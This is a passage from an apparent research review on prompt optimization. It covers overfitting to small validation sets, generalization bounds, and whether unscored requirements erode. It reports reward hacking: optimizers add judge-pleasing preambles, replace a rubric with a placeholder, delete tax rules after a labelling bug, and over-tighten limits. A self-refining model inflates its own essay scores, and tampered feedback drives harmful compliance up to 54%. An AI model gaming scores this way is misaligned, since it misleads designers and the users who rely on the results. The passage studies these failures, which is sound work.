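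Choosing the highest-scoring prompt can be reasonable even if luck has inflated its reported score. On a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, OPRO's default settings allowed up to 1,600 prompts per task, each tested on at most 50 examples. If all 1,600 had a true accuracy of 80% and their scores on 50 examples were independent, the best score would average about 96%. The real prompts were tested on the same examples and differed in quality, so luck probably added less than this 16-point gap.

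Current optimizers have the same problem when the validation set is small. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with a recent small Qwen model as the task model and 16 validation items, and compared the gain on those items with the gain on 600 held-out ones:

| Task | Gain on validation items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type (TREC) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
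| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. Sixteen items is close to the low end of what is used in practice. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 for validation and gives 20 to 100 as the usual range for GEPA.

The bank example shows how a selection error can lead to drift. A designer who sees a gain of almost 19 points might accept a stiffer tone or a missing page number in exchange. The true gain was so small that it could have been zero, so she would have accepted those flaws for little or no improvement.

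A larger validation set makes the score more accurate but doesn't always produce a better prompt. MIPROv2's held-out gain on the question-sorting task rose from 5.8 points with 16 validation items to 11.4 with 256. GEPA's held-out gains did not grow, apparently because testing each promising prompt on more items left less of the budget for finding new ones. In its longer runs, GEPA collected 91 prompts with the small set and 9 with the large one.

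### Reusing the validation set

Most optimizers use the same validation items in every round, so a prompt that scores well by luck keeps that score, and later rewrites have to beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It might block harmful rewrites, but it might also keep better prompts from replacing a mediocre one. In their simple loops, which kept any rewrite with a higher score, the excess built up over the first few rounds. By the later rounds it averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

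Two obvious remedies did little to improve the prompts. Drawing new validation items every round didn't improve the final prompt in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. Their other remedy, requiring a rewrite to pass a statistical test before it replaced the current prompt, lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on the question-sorting task.

*P²O* (2026) argues that a prompt which merely memorizes training answers gains nothing on a separate validation split, so GEPA discards it. This is a good argument against memorized training answers, but it doesn't rule out prompts that score well on the validation items by luck. Validation also may not work mainly as a filter. In one configuration, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found that validation helped when the optimizer could choose among five new prompts, but found no significant benefit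 when there was only one to accept or reject. The benefit seemed to come from having more chances to find a good prompt, which also makes it more likely that the chosen prompt scored well partly by luck.

Other studies found smaller gaps. Mitra and Mahmud measured average gains of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items across 17 rewritten prompts. Their hearsay prompt rose from 76% to 96% on validation but gained only one correct answer on the test set. A search for eight-word sequences shared with the benchmark data found only a generic maths phrase and an answer template, so copying was not an obvious cause.

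Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that the winning prompt scored on average 1 to 3 points higher than a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts. Some of that difference reflects weaker prompts on the shortlist rather than luck. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), a study of data extraction from hospital discharge summaries, compared agreement between prompts on the 150 notes used for refinement and on 150 held-out notes, and found no noticeable gap. Because it measured agreement, this is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

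### Why short prompts may resist overfitting

There is also a theoretical reason to expect small gaps. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, point out that prompts are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. This leaves far fewer possibilities than the continuous settings of a neural network, and so less room to fit accidents of the sample. The simplest bound of this kind holds with probability 1 − δ:

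true error ≤ error on the sample + √((log N + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here N is the number of prompts the optimizer could have chosen, n is the number of examples, and the logarithms are natural. For 20 prompts fixed in advance, 100 questions and δ = 5%, the margin is 17 points. This is well above the average excess of 7.5 points because the bound must also hold for unusually lucky samples.

An optimizer that can write any text has many more prompts to choose from. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible prompts of length L, so log N is L × log V. For a 20-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 10,000 examples, the margin is about 10 points. With 2,000 tokens instead of 20, or 100 examples instead of 10,000, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

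Most strings of tokens are gibberish that no optimizer would propose, so counting them all makes the bound looser than necessary. Akinwande and colleagues therefore replace log N with the negative logarithm of the prompt's probability under a language model, plus small correction terms. Ordinary phrases get a tighter bound because they are more probable. Their best-known case used handwritten prompts to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a benchmark with over a million training images. The error was 24.3% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. The simple bound put the true error at no more than 44.8%, and the refined bound at no more than 31.9%. In another experiment, they gave some training images random labels, and their search could not find prompts that fitted the false labels.

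This is good evidence that short prompts cannot memorize much, but the ImageNet result depends on a huge dataset. With only 20 training images for each of ten categories, Akinwande and colleagues found prompts with a training error of 2.0% and a test error of 13.8%, and the refined bound rose to 63.4%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports that the method gives useless bounds with fewer than about 1,000 examples. Madras and colleagues improved the method by first giving the language model a description of the task, which makes relevant prompts more probable. For the prompt "Is this hate speech?", the bound was then 46.8%, compared with a test error of 11.2%. A longer prompt optimized for accuracy alone had a training error of 8.7%, a test error of 14.1% and a bound of 163%, partly because the program had tested it on fewer examples.

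### Longer prompts and quoted examples

The prompts that current optimizers write can run to more than a page. Each added token lowers a prompt's probability and loosens the bound. Quoted training examples can loosen it a lot, because a language model that hasn't seen the data can't easily predict the names and figures in them. In the extreme case, a prompt could list every training question with its answer and get a perfect score on those questions without helping on new ones. Mitra and Mahmud measured the effect of access to the answers in a diagnostic run on the hearsay task. Accuracy reached 95.3% when they gave the optimizer the test items as feedback, and 73.4% when they withheld them.

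Several experiments suggest that long prompts overfit, though a loose bound alone does not prove it. In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised a prompt to fix hard cases. Accuracy rose to 88.9%, then fell to 73.2% after 12 steps as the prompt grew past 1,000 tokens and filled with special procedures. *TextReg* (2026) also associates overfitting with longer prompts and narrow rules, and warns that such prompts may do well on held-out items from the same source but fail on related tasks. Even one bad rule can cause overfitting. In *BayesPO* (2026), a prompt tuned on six examples acquired an overly specific length limit, and its test accuracy was 49%, compared with 81% for the prompt APE produced.

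An experiment also supports the theory by showing that overfitted results are hard to reproduce from short descriptions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studied AI agents that developed machine learning models and were told to maximize the validation score by any means. A new agent then tried to reproduce each result from a 128-token description of the strategy. It failed in all 38 cases where the original result was clearly overfitted, and in only 6 of the other 64.

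A prompt's length alone is not a reliable sign of overfitting. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's detailed instructions can generalize better than prompts built mostly from worked examples, contrary to earlier findings. A page-long general procedure will probably work better on new cases than a short rule that happens to fit six examples.

STEVE, the method from Xu and colleagues, guards against narrow rules by checking each rewrite on a fresh sample of 20 training examples that the seed prompt got right. It accepts the rewrite only if the gains on the hard cases clearly outweigh the losses on this sample. Because the sample is always drawn from the seed prompt's successes, this check can also catch the gradual losses that HAPO's retention check can miss.

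### The limits of a fresh test set

The standard fix is to score the seed prompt and the final prompt on a test set of items not used in the optimization. Hu and Tang found that even 64 such items removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. The designer also has to wait until the end to use the test set. If she checks the test score, revises the prompt and checks again, she is using the test set to choose the prompt, and its score becomes inflated too.

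A fresh test set cannot show that the metric is wrong, because the designer scores the new items with the same metric. If the dishwasher prompt instructs the assistant to guess when the manual has no answer, the prompt may score about the same on the validation questions and on 500 new ones, but customers will still get made-up answers.

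## Raising the score without serving its purpose

The dishwasher company wants its customers to get sound advice, but a program can only score answers by matching them to an answer key or having a judge model grade them. That score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the score the designer would be content to see optimized, and in most projects nobody computes it. Some wordings of the instructions raise the proxy reward but leave the true reward unchanged or even lower it.

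A measured score has three parts:

measured score = true quality + scoring error + luck.

A larger validation set reduces the effect of luck on scores, but it doesn't reduce scoring error. Suppose a judge model passes 80% of the answers written under prompt A, and 80% deserve to pass. Under prompt B it passes 85%, though only 75% deserve it, because B makes the assistant open every answer with "According to the manual" and the judge model grades such answers generously. With 100 questions and independent scores, A scores higher by luck about 18% of the time. With 1,600 questions, it almost never does. Adding questions reduces overfitting, but here it also makes the program more likely to choose the worse prompt.

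Some scoring errors are harmless. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi points out that a judge model which adds the same bonus to every output still ranks the outputs correctly. An error becomes harmful when it favours some outputs and the optimizer can find a wording that produces them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a study of GEPA on deliberately flawed rewards, counts behaviour as reward hacking only if it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Wahi would also include exploits that leave quality unchanged, which seems right for prompts, since a higher score without any improvement still misleads the designer.

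### Wording that wins over the judge model

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what went wrong during several months of running prompt optimizers on systems that review contracts and code. In one case, the task model had to find faulty contract clauses and explain the fault, and a judge model compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge model favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the task model became no more precise at finding faulty clauses. Most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases, so the exact figures mean little. Still, rerunning an unchanged set usually moved the result by at most one case, so luck can't explain a rise this large.

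The scoring program can be at fault as well as the judge model. In another of Wahi's systems, the optimizer was rewriting the judge model's prompt to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to a set of reference ratings. It replaced the grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge model then wrote prose with no ratings, and the scoring program gave each missing rating a default value of 3. The reference ratings were closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s that the judge model had been giving, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program therefore selected the prompt with no rubric.

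Wahi tried the obvious remedy, improving the judge model, but rewriting its rubric helped little. Over four rounds of stricter definitions and extra checks, exact agreement with the reference ratings stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than at the start. Agreement rose to 51.9% when the judge model had to write its reasons before its rating instead of after. The final gain amounts to five of the 54 code repositories, and a model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54, so this is weak evidence for any particular remedy.

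A more promising change is to have the judge model solve the problem itself before it sees the answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this on grade-school maths, using answers from models that had trained against a judge model and become better at getting answers accepted than at maths. In the two training runs examined, a small judge model accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it read them straight away, but at most 1% when it first had to commit to its own solution. This works only if the judge model can solve the problem and the problem has a definite answer, which rules out most questions of tone or style.

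### Prompt hacking in the PrefPO study

Wahi's cases show that optimizers can exploit a flawed score, but not how often they do. Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how often prompt hacking occurs. They started with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences or a forbidden letter. They kept the 148 prompts on which GPT-4o, their task model, failed at least once in 20 runs. They then used TextGrad and their own optimizer, PrefPO, to rewrite each prompt separately over 15 rounds, with GPT-5 as the optimizer model.

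One round of PrefPO goes as follows:

1. The program draws two prompts from a pool, and the task model answers both.
2. GPT-5 compares the two answers against a written list of criteria, without seeing the prompts, and explains which is better.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the losing prompt using that explanation.
4. The new prompt joins the pool.

TextGrad instead repeatedly criticizes and revises a single prompt. Singhal and colleagues also tried a variant, PrefPO-Minimal, which asks GPT-5 to change as little as possible. For each item, the program selected the first prompt that passed its checks in all 20 runs, or the one with the highest pass rate if none did.

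To detect prompt hacking, another model, GPT-4.1, read the prompts alongside their criteria and voted three times on whether each was hacked. A prompt counted as hacked if it restricted the answer's structure or format more than the criteria did. Restrictions on content did not count.

| | Original prompts | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO-Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as prompt hacking | 12.8% | 86% | 37% | 31% |
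| Passed all 20 runs | none, by selection | 84.5% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| Length compared with the original | 1 | 14.7 times | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Increase in repeated text | – | 11.7 points | 4.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Clarity and upkeep, rated by GPT-4.1 (out of 6) | 5.50 | 2.76 | 5.16 | 5.26 |

Many of the flagged prompts had tightened a number, and one cut a limit of 300 words to 200. Others banned words or phrases that the original allowed. GPT-4.1's instructions included examples of what counts as hacking and what doesn't. In one example, the criteria for a newspaper advertisement allowed up to 199 words and three to five uses of "unfortunately", so a prompt that required at most 150 words and exactly three uses counts as hacking. In another, the task was to avoid the letter "c", and the prompt listed dozens of forbidden words, from "can" to "convincing". That prompt passes because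 every word on the list contains a "c" and was already forbidden.

GPT-4.1 flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had touched, and this shows how blurred this line is. It flagged one for requesting startup ideas "in English", which the criteria didn't mention. If GPT-4.1 wrongly flags 12.8% of all clean prompts and never misses a hacked one, the corrected rates are about 84% for TextGrad, 28% for PrefPO and 21% for PrefPO-Minimal. Even these rates may overstate PrefPO's advantage, because GPT-4.1 had to check every line of a prompt for extra restrictions, and TextGrad's prompts had far more lines in which it could raise a false alarm.

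The study has other weaknesses. Singhal and colleagues were testing their own method, and no human checked the hacking verdicts. Sixteen of their coworkers rated the prompts for ten items on clarity and ease of upkeep. They also preferred PrefPO's, by 3.53 to 2.60 out of 6, but agreed with one another only slightly. The reason for PrefPO's lower hacking rate is also uncertain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers leads to gentler edits than criticizing one, and that changes accumulate less when only the losing prompt is rewritten, but they didn't test either idea separately. The hacking rate and the pass rate were both about 6 or 7 points lower with the request for minimal changes, but with 148 prompts neither difference is large enough to rely on. TextGrad's hacking rate is so far above the baseline, though, that it probably did hack most of its prompts, by the definition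 in GPT-4.1's instructions.

### Safety margin or fault?

A prompt that asks for 65 sentences when 50 would do leaves a safety margin, because language models miscount and the selection rule penalized every miscount. Raising a prompt's success rate from 95% to 99% raises its chance of passing 20 runs in a row from 36% to 82%. Under such a rule, a small gain in reliability outweighs almost any loss of freedom that the checks don't measure.

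If a form cuts off text at 300 words, a prompt that caps answers at 280 gives up 20 words to avoid a broken sentence. Some designers would approve this edit if they saw it, so it wouldn't be drift. But the margin should be in proportion to the error it guards against. If the task model overshoots by up to 15 words, a cap of 280 is reasonable, but 200 is too low. To guard against answers that are too short, the prompt needs only to require "at least 65" words, not "exactly 65".

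The margin also remains after the reason for it is gone. GPT-4o met all the instructions in 39.9% of single attempts on these 148 prompts, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5. A company that moves its optimized prompt to a newer model keeps restrictions that compensated for the older model's mistakes, and may no longer know why they are there. If an exact check exists, it is usually better to keep the designer's original limit, check each answer and ask the model to try again when an answer fails. Checking and retrying take some computing time but don't rule out answers that were already acceptable.

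Like "exactly 65", any tightened limit is best treated as drift until the designer accepts it, because the optimizer has no information about whether she wanted the freedom the limit removes.

### Why optimized prompts grow

TextGrad's prompt for the coffee-shop poem grew long because each failure can lead to a new rule and nothing in the loop removes old ones. A long prompt doesn't necessarily indicate reward hacking, but each added rule may restrict something the designer left open, and a longer prompt is harder to review.

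*ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in GEPA. The experiments started several optimizers from deliberately weak prompts on seven tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the task model. The starting prompts averaged 214 characters, and GEPA's finished prompts averaged 1,878. The paper's own optimizer, ESPO, which also proposes merging rules and deleting harmful ones, averaged 1,004 characters and was more accurate, at 74.7% compared with 70.9%. On a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts, GEPA's prompt was nearly three times as long as ESPO's for practically the same accuracy. Like PrefPO's, these results come from the method's inventors. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own optimizer's prompts often grew from round to round, but the longer ones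 didn't reliably score higher on development data.

How much a prompt grows depends heavily on the optimizer. In tests with an open Llama model, *CAPO* (2025) found that the best prompts from OPRO were about 1.4 times as long as the starting prompts, those from PromptWizard were 23 times as long, and those from EvoPrompt were slightly shorter. Optimized prompts can also be shorter than handwritten ones. *Textual User Taste* (2026) reports that, for a system that describes users' tastes to a recommendation engine, a prompt optimized with MIPROv2 and a related tool was a third as long as the best handwritten one.

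Repetition alone is also a poor sign of hacking. On the nine reasoning tasks that Singhal and colleagues tested, MIPROv2's prompts were 34% repetitive, compared with 1.4% for PrefPO's. MIPROv2 puts up to eight worked examples into a prompt, and examples that share a format tend to repeat phrases.

### Self-refinement and the essay study

Self-refinement needs only a model that criticizes and revises its own output, whereas prompt optimizers usually need many examples and a scoring program. Self-refinement normally changes only the answer, for better or worse, but the same loop can revise a prompt or a memory file, and then a mistake affects every later answer. It is also a simple setting for observing how a judge model's scores diverge from human scores.

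Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used it to edit 23 personal essays from college applications. The loop had these steps:

1. A human-written essay and a rubric go to a language model in the role of judge. The rubric covers grammar, depth, detail and style.
2. The judge writes comments and gives scores from 1 to 10.
3. The same language model, in the role of author, reads the comments and scores and rewrites the essay.
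4. The new version goes back to the judge, and the loop repeats until there are five rewrites.

Pan and colleagues ran this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They varied whether each role could see one or three previous rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. People with a background in the humanities then graded the essays with the same rubric. Each essay had three graders, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay. For comparison, a second copy of the judge graded each essay without seeing the earlier conversation.

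With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge's scores rose far above the human ones as the rewriting went on. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The scores from the copy that hadn't seen the conversation stayed close to the human graders' scores, so using a language model as judge couldn't by itself explain the gap. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking because it happens inside a conversation, without training. On the grammar part of the rubric, however, human and judge scores rose together throughout, probably because both could recognize a corrected error.

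The gap appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, even though that pair had more information in total than a pair with one round each. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the two roles to misread the rubric in the same way, so that the author makes the changes the judge overrates. Using different models for the two roles would have been a good test of this explanation, but the study did not include that condition.

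GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the scores humans gave it rose toward the end. This was an early sign that the problem might shrink as models improve, though two old models aren't enough to establish a trend.

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), whose first author is a different Pan, describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers. The tweets became more toxic as engagement rose, a side effect the loop didn't score. The engagement score itself may have been accurate, whereas in the essay study the judge misgraded the quality it was meant to measure.

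### What later tests add

Newer models still have trouble revising their own work without feedback from outside the conversation on whether it improved. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gave people and models a second attempt at three tasks. People improved on all three, by 4.7% to 17.8%. No model improved consistently, and on the most subjective task, rating films from reviews, every model got worse, by 5.1% to 29.2%.

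However, quality can fall after revision for reasons other than reward hacking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into web code and revise the result seven times using its own comments and scores. The true reward was an exact measure of similarity to the correct table, from 0 to 1. On 476 financial tables, the average fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with 41.6% of the tables getting worse and 23.9% improving. On 272 tables from other documents, the average barely changed. Kim then removed the judge's comments and told the model only to improve its previous answer. Quality fell by the same amount on the 99 tables that both versions of the loop completed, so the comments hadn't caused the decline. The model was damaging correct parts of the table each time it rewrote the whole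 table, and an instruction to preserve the structure made severe losses rarer.

The judge model still failed in a different way. Picking the best of Kim's eight versions of each table would have raised quality on both sets of documents. Picking by the judge's scores achieved about a quarter of that gain on the mixed documents and lowered quality on the financial ones. Nearly half of the comparisons on one set were ties. A refinement loop needs a judge that can tell which of two similar drafts is better, and a model can lack that ability even if its grades are roughly sensible over many documents.

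The finding about shared context has partial support. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, a review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly different from the fresh session. Repeating a review in the same session seems to be the mistake, and the evidence that a fresh session beats a single self-review is weak.

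*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested whether a more careful judge model would help. An agent repeatedly changed a product that simulated users then tried out. It described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the users' response did not improve in 56% of them. A judge model read the whole product, the changes and its own past verdicts, yet 44% of the changes it accepted had made things worse. On a second task, where success could be verified by inspecting the product, the same judge accepted no false progress. This was a small pilot, but its results fit the essay study, in which the judge was reliable on grammar but not on depth or style.

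Refinement works when the feedback is good. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), four models revised their programs for difficult optimization problems over four hours, with a measured score after every attempt, and their average rating rose by more than 400 points. A judge model can also help by rejecting bad revisions. When *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) let a model revise its answers freely, they grew wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Adding a judging step that could keep the old version prevented most of this. Kim found no such benefit from cautious acceptance rules, perhaps because differences are harder to see between two versions of a table than between two answers in prose.

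Rewriting an instruction can even remove a loophole. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) gave models rubrics with planted flaws, and the models exploited the flaws in 50% to 70% of cases. He then had each model criticize its own answer, revise the rubric and answer again under the new one, which reduced exploitation by over 90%. The models could presumably tell what the flaws were meant to distort, but a designer can't count on a model to do so when the flaw is a slight preference for certain phrases.

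### Corrupted feedback

Nobody tampered with the feedback in these cases, though it was sometimes wrong. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone does. They ran TextGrad with GPT-4.1 and measured how often the resulting assistant complied with harmful requests. The rate was 7% at the start.

Harmful requests in the training data did little damage when the scores were genuine and measured helpfulness. The optimizer responded by making the prompt more cautious, and compliance with harmful requests never rose above 5%. With false scores, compliance reached 54% at the worst point of the run, although the optimizer was still instructed to aim for helpfulness. A second optimizer gave almost the same result. False comments from an outsider with no access to the scoring system raised compliance by 23 percentage points, and clearly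 marking the untrusted text for the optimizer reduced the increase to 7 points. These figures describe the worst of 50 steps, so a prompt taken from a random step would usually be less harmful.

Deliberate tampering is sabotage, not drift, but one finding applies to honest designers too. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the helpfulness score with genuine scores that took less account of safety, the harmful requests alone raised compliance to around 25%. The helpfulness score had been protecting the assistant, though nobody had intended this.

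Ordinary mistakes can corrupt feedback as well. *COBALT* (2026) found that recent models that receive wrong test results for their code often change the code to fit those results. In one of Wahi's contract systems, a data-processing bug reversed some human verdicts, so a contract with missing tax clauses was labelled compliant. The task model correctly reported the missing clauses and lost points for it. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, and the score went up.

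## What happens to requirements that are not scored

A score can be accurate for everything it measures and still omit some requirements, such as the dishwasher assistant's page citations. There is a simple argument that optimization will damage unscored requirements like this one.

### The argument from unscored requirements

The argument runs as follows:

1. The program chooses between prompts by the metric alone.
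2. The optimizer model may rewrite any part of the prompt, including the sentences that state unscored requirements.
3. Some of these requirements compete with the metric, so a prompt that breaks them can score higher.
4. Optimization will therefore erode unscored requirements.

How the program chooses and what the optimizer model may rewrite are facts about the software, and they hold for the main optimizers in their standard setup. Whether a requirement competes with the metric is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between requirements. For the dishwasher assistant, admitting that the manual has no answer competes with the metric, because a guess is sometimes right. Citing a page may not compete, and could even help if looking for the page makes the assistant read the manual more carefully.

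Suppose the optimizer model writes several candidate prompts and the program keeps the one with the highest score. If scores and compliance with a requirement both vary roughly normally among the candidates, the average change in compliance is

change = m + r × i × s.

Here m is the average candidate's compliance minus the seed prompt's, r is the correlation between compliance and score among the candidates, and s is the standard deviation of their compliance. The top score's average lead over the mean, in standard deviations, is i, which is 1.87 for 20 candidates. With s = 5 points, choosing the top scorer lowers compliance by 4.7 points on average if r = −0.5 and raises it by the same amount if r = +0.5. If r is zero, compliance changes only through m, which reflects how the optimizer model tends to edit.

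The argument holds in general only if r or m is negative for most requirements, and nothing about the software guarantees that.

### A preregistered test

Han and Kim tested the argument in October 2026. Before the main runs, they committed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests to a tagged version of their code repository. This is a form of preregistration, which keeps researchers from choosing an analysis after they know its result.

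The optimizers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad each ran three times on three tasks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several paragraphs, SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a single passage, and IFEval is the set of checkable instructions used in the PrefPO study. The task model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the optimizer model was Claude Sonnet 5.5. The optimizers could rewrite the instructions but not add worked examples.

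The seed prompt for HotpotQA stated the requirements described earlier on format, citation, abstention (answering "UNANSWERABLE") and length (at most 20 words). The SQuAD 2.0 prompt omitted the citation requirement. Code checked each requirement. An output passed the format check only if it was a single JSON object, a structured block of text that other software can read, with nothing else around it. It passed the citation check if every title it cited appeared among the supplied paragraphs and, when the question was answerable, it cited at least one.

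To score exact matches, a program took the first JSON object anywhere in the output, so extra text around it did not lower the score. An output with no JSON object counted as wrong and as a violation of every other requirement that applied. Han and Kim also fixed this rule in advance, and it mattered a great deal.

Abstention was the requirement tested most severely, because all the training and validation questions had answers and abstaining could only lose points during optimization. Unanswerable questions appeared only in the test sets, where they made up a third of HotpotQA and half of SQuAD 2.0.

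On HotpotQA, the preregistered results seemed to clearly confirm that the optimizers cause regressions. Exact match rose from 0.193 under the seed prompt to 0.536 with GEPA, 0.406 with MIPROv2 and 0.517 with TextGrad, while citations regressed by a net 22.3, 41.6 and 10.7 points, respectively. New violations exceeded the noise floor in all 36 HotpotQA comparisons, and all three optimizers met the preregistered criterion for causing regressions.

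The other tasks gave the argument little support. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 0.350 to between 0.720 and 0.780. Abstention violations fell by 2.0 to 5.7 points, and answer length hardly changed. On IFEval, the seed prompt already scored 0.908, and the optimizers found nothing better. A few groups of IFEval instructions met the criterion only because a single item flipped in all three runs, and Han and Kim do not treat these as evidence of regression.

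### Answers that ran out of room

Violations of the citation, abstention and length requirements rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs, which suggested a common cause. Han and Kim looked for it after seeing the results, so the following analysis was not preregistered.

Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 (98.4%) came from outputs with no readable JSON object. The optimized prompts had led the task model to reason in prose before writing the object, and long reasoning used up the 200-token output limit before the answer began. All 1,629 unreadable outputs in the question-answering experiments were exactly 200 tokens long.

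When Han and Kim counted only the questions on which both prompts produced a readable object, net regression was between −2.7 and +1.0 points on citation, abstention and length. That comparison leaves out the questions on which the model reasoned longest, and those might be the ones where it cites badly. Han and Kim avoided this problem by rerunning the same prompts with the limit raised to 1,024 tokens and nothing else changed.

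| HotpotQA test set | Token limit | Seed prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| | 1,024 | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Outputs with no readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression, citation (points) | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
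| Net regression, abstention (points) | 200 | – | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
| | 1,024 | – | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Net regression, length (points) | 200 | – | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
| | 1,024 | – | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

With enough room, the optimized prompts produced even more accurate answers, and a slightly higher share of the citations were valid. The task model abstained on 87.8% to 90.4% of the unanswerable questions under these prompts, compared with 89.3% under the seed prompt. This similarity is the most surprising result in the study, because abstaining had competed with the metric on every training question.

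The seed prompt's outputs already broke the format requirement about 90% of the time on HotpotQA, so compliance on the preregistered measure had almost no room to fall, and it rose. But most of the seed prompt's violations were code fences, the markers that set off a block of code, which software can easily strip. At 1,024 tokens, 26% to 62% of outputs under the optimized prompts had reasoning before the object, compared with 2.7% under the seed prompt.

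Whether a designer would reject this change depends on her software. A program that accepts only JSON fails on every such output, while a more flexible one can extract the answer, although the outputs are longer. If she had kept the 200-token limit, up to 47% of her users would have received no answer from a prompt whose score had more than doubled. This is clearly drift, although it came from one change in behaviour and not from separate losses in citation, abstention and length.

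Han and Kim also planned an exploratory check of whether regressions followed the deletion of a requirement from the prompt. The key phrase survived in 61 of 63 cases, but 27 of those 61 still showed a regression, so deletion did not explain those 27 regressions. The check looked only for matching text, so it could not detect whether a new sentence elsewhere had weakened or contradicted the requirement.

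The study cannot rule out slower erosion. It used one task model, and with so few runs it could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more. Each run tried 1 to 10 distinct prompts, far fewer than in the optimizers' original papers. In the formula above, i is about 1.5 for the best of 10 prompts and 2.5 for the best of 100, so a longer search would put more pressure on any requirement that competes with the metric.

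### Why two simple gates failed

Han and Kim also tried two gates to protect the unscored requirements. A gate counted as a success if it at least halved new violations and lowered exact match by no more than one point. Neither gate met this standard on the question-answering tasks.

After optimization, the selection gate tested the three best candidates from each run on the validation questions plus 50 unanswerable ones. It rejected any candidate with a net regression on any unscored requirement. On HotpotQA, it rejected all 21 optimized candidates and returned the seed prompt every time, which erased the whole accuracy gain. These rejections were correct under the 200-token limit, but the gate could only accept or reject prompts, not raise the limit, which would have solved most of the problem.

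The rule was also too strict for the amount of data. Suppose a prompt is exactly as good as the seed, but noise gives it a one-in-five chance of showing a net loss on each requirement. With three independent requirements, as on SQuAD 2.0, that prompt would fail 49% of the time. The optimized prompts did little harm on SQuAD 2.0, but the gate still returned the seed prompt in four of nine runs. Average exact match fell to between 0.497 and 0.612.

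During optimization, the in-loop gate gave a score of zero to any output that violated a requirement, and the optimizer model received a description of the violation. With GEPA, the share of HotpotQA outputs in strict JSON rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, but exact match fell by 6 points. With TextGrad, the share rose from 63.6% to 78.4%, and exact match fell by 14 points. New violations fell by 28% to 69%, and by less than half for most requirements.

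MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt in all six of its gated runs on the question-answering tasks. The seed prompt's code fences made nearly every output score zero, so the search began with a score of at most 0.055. Han and Kim did not establish why MIPROv2 never adopted another candidate, but a score that is almost always zero gives an optimizer little information for comparing prompts.

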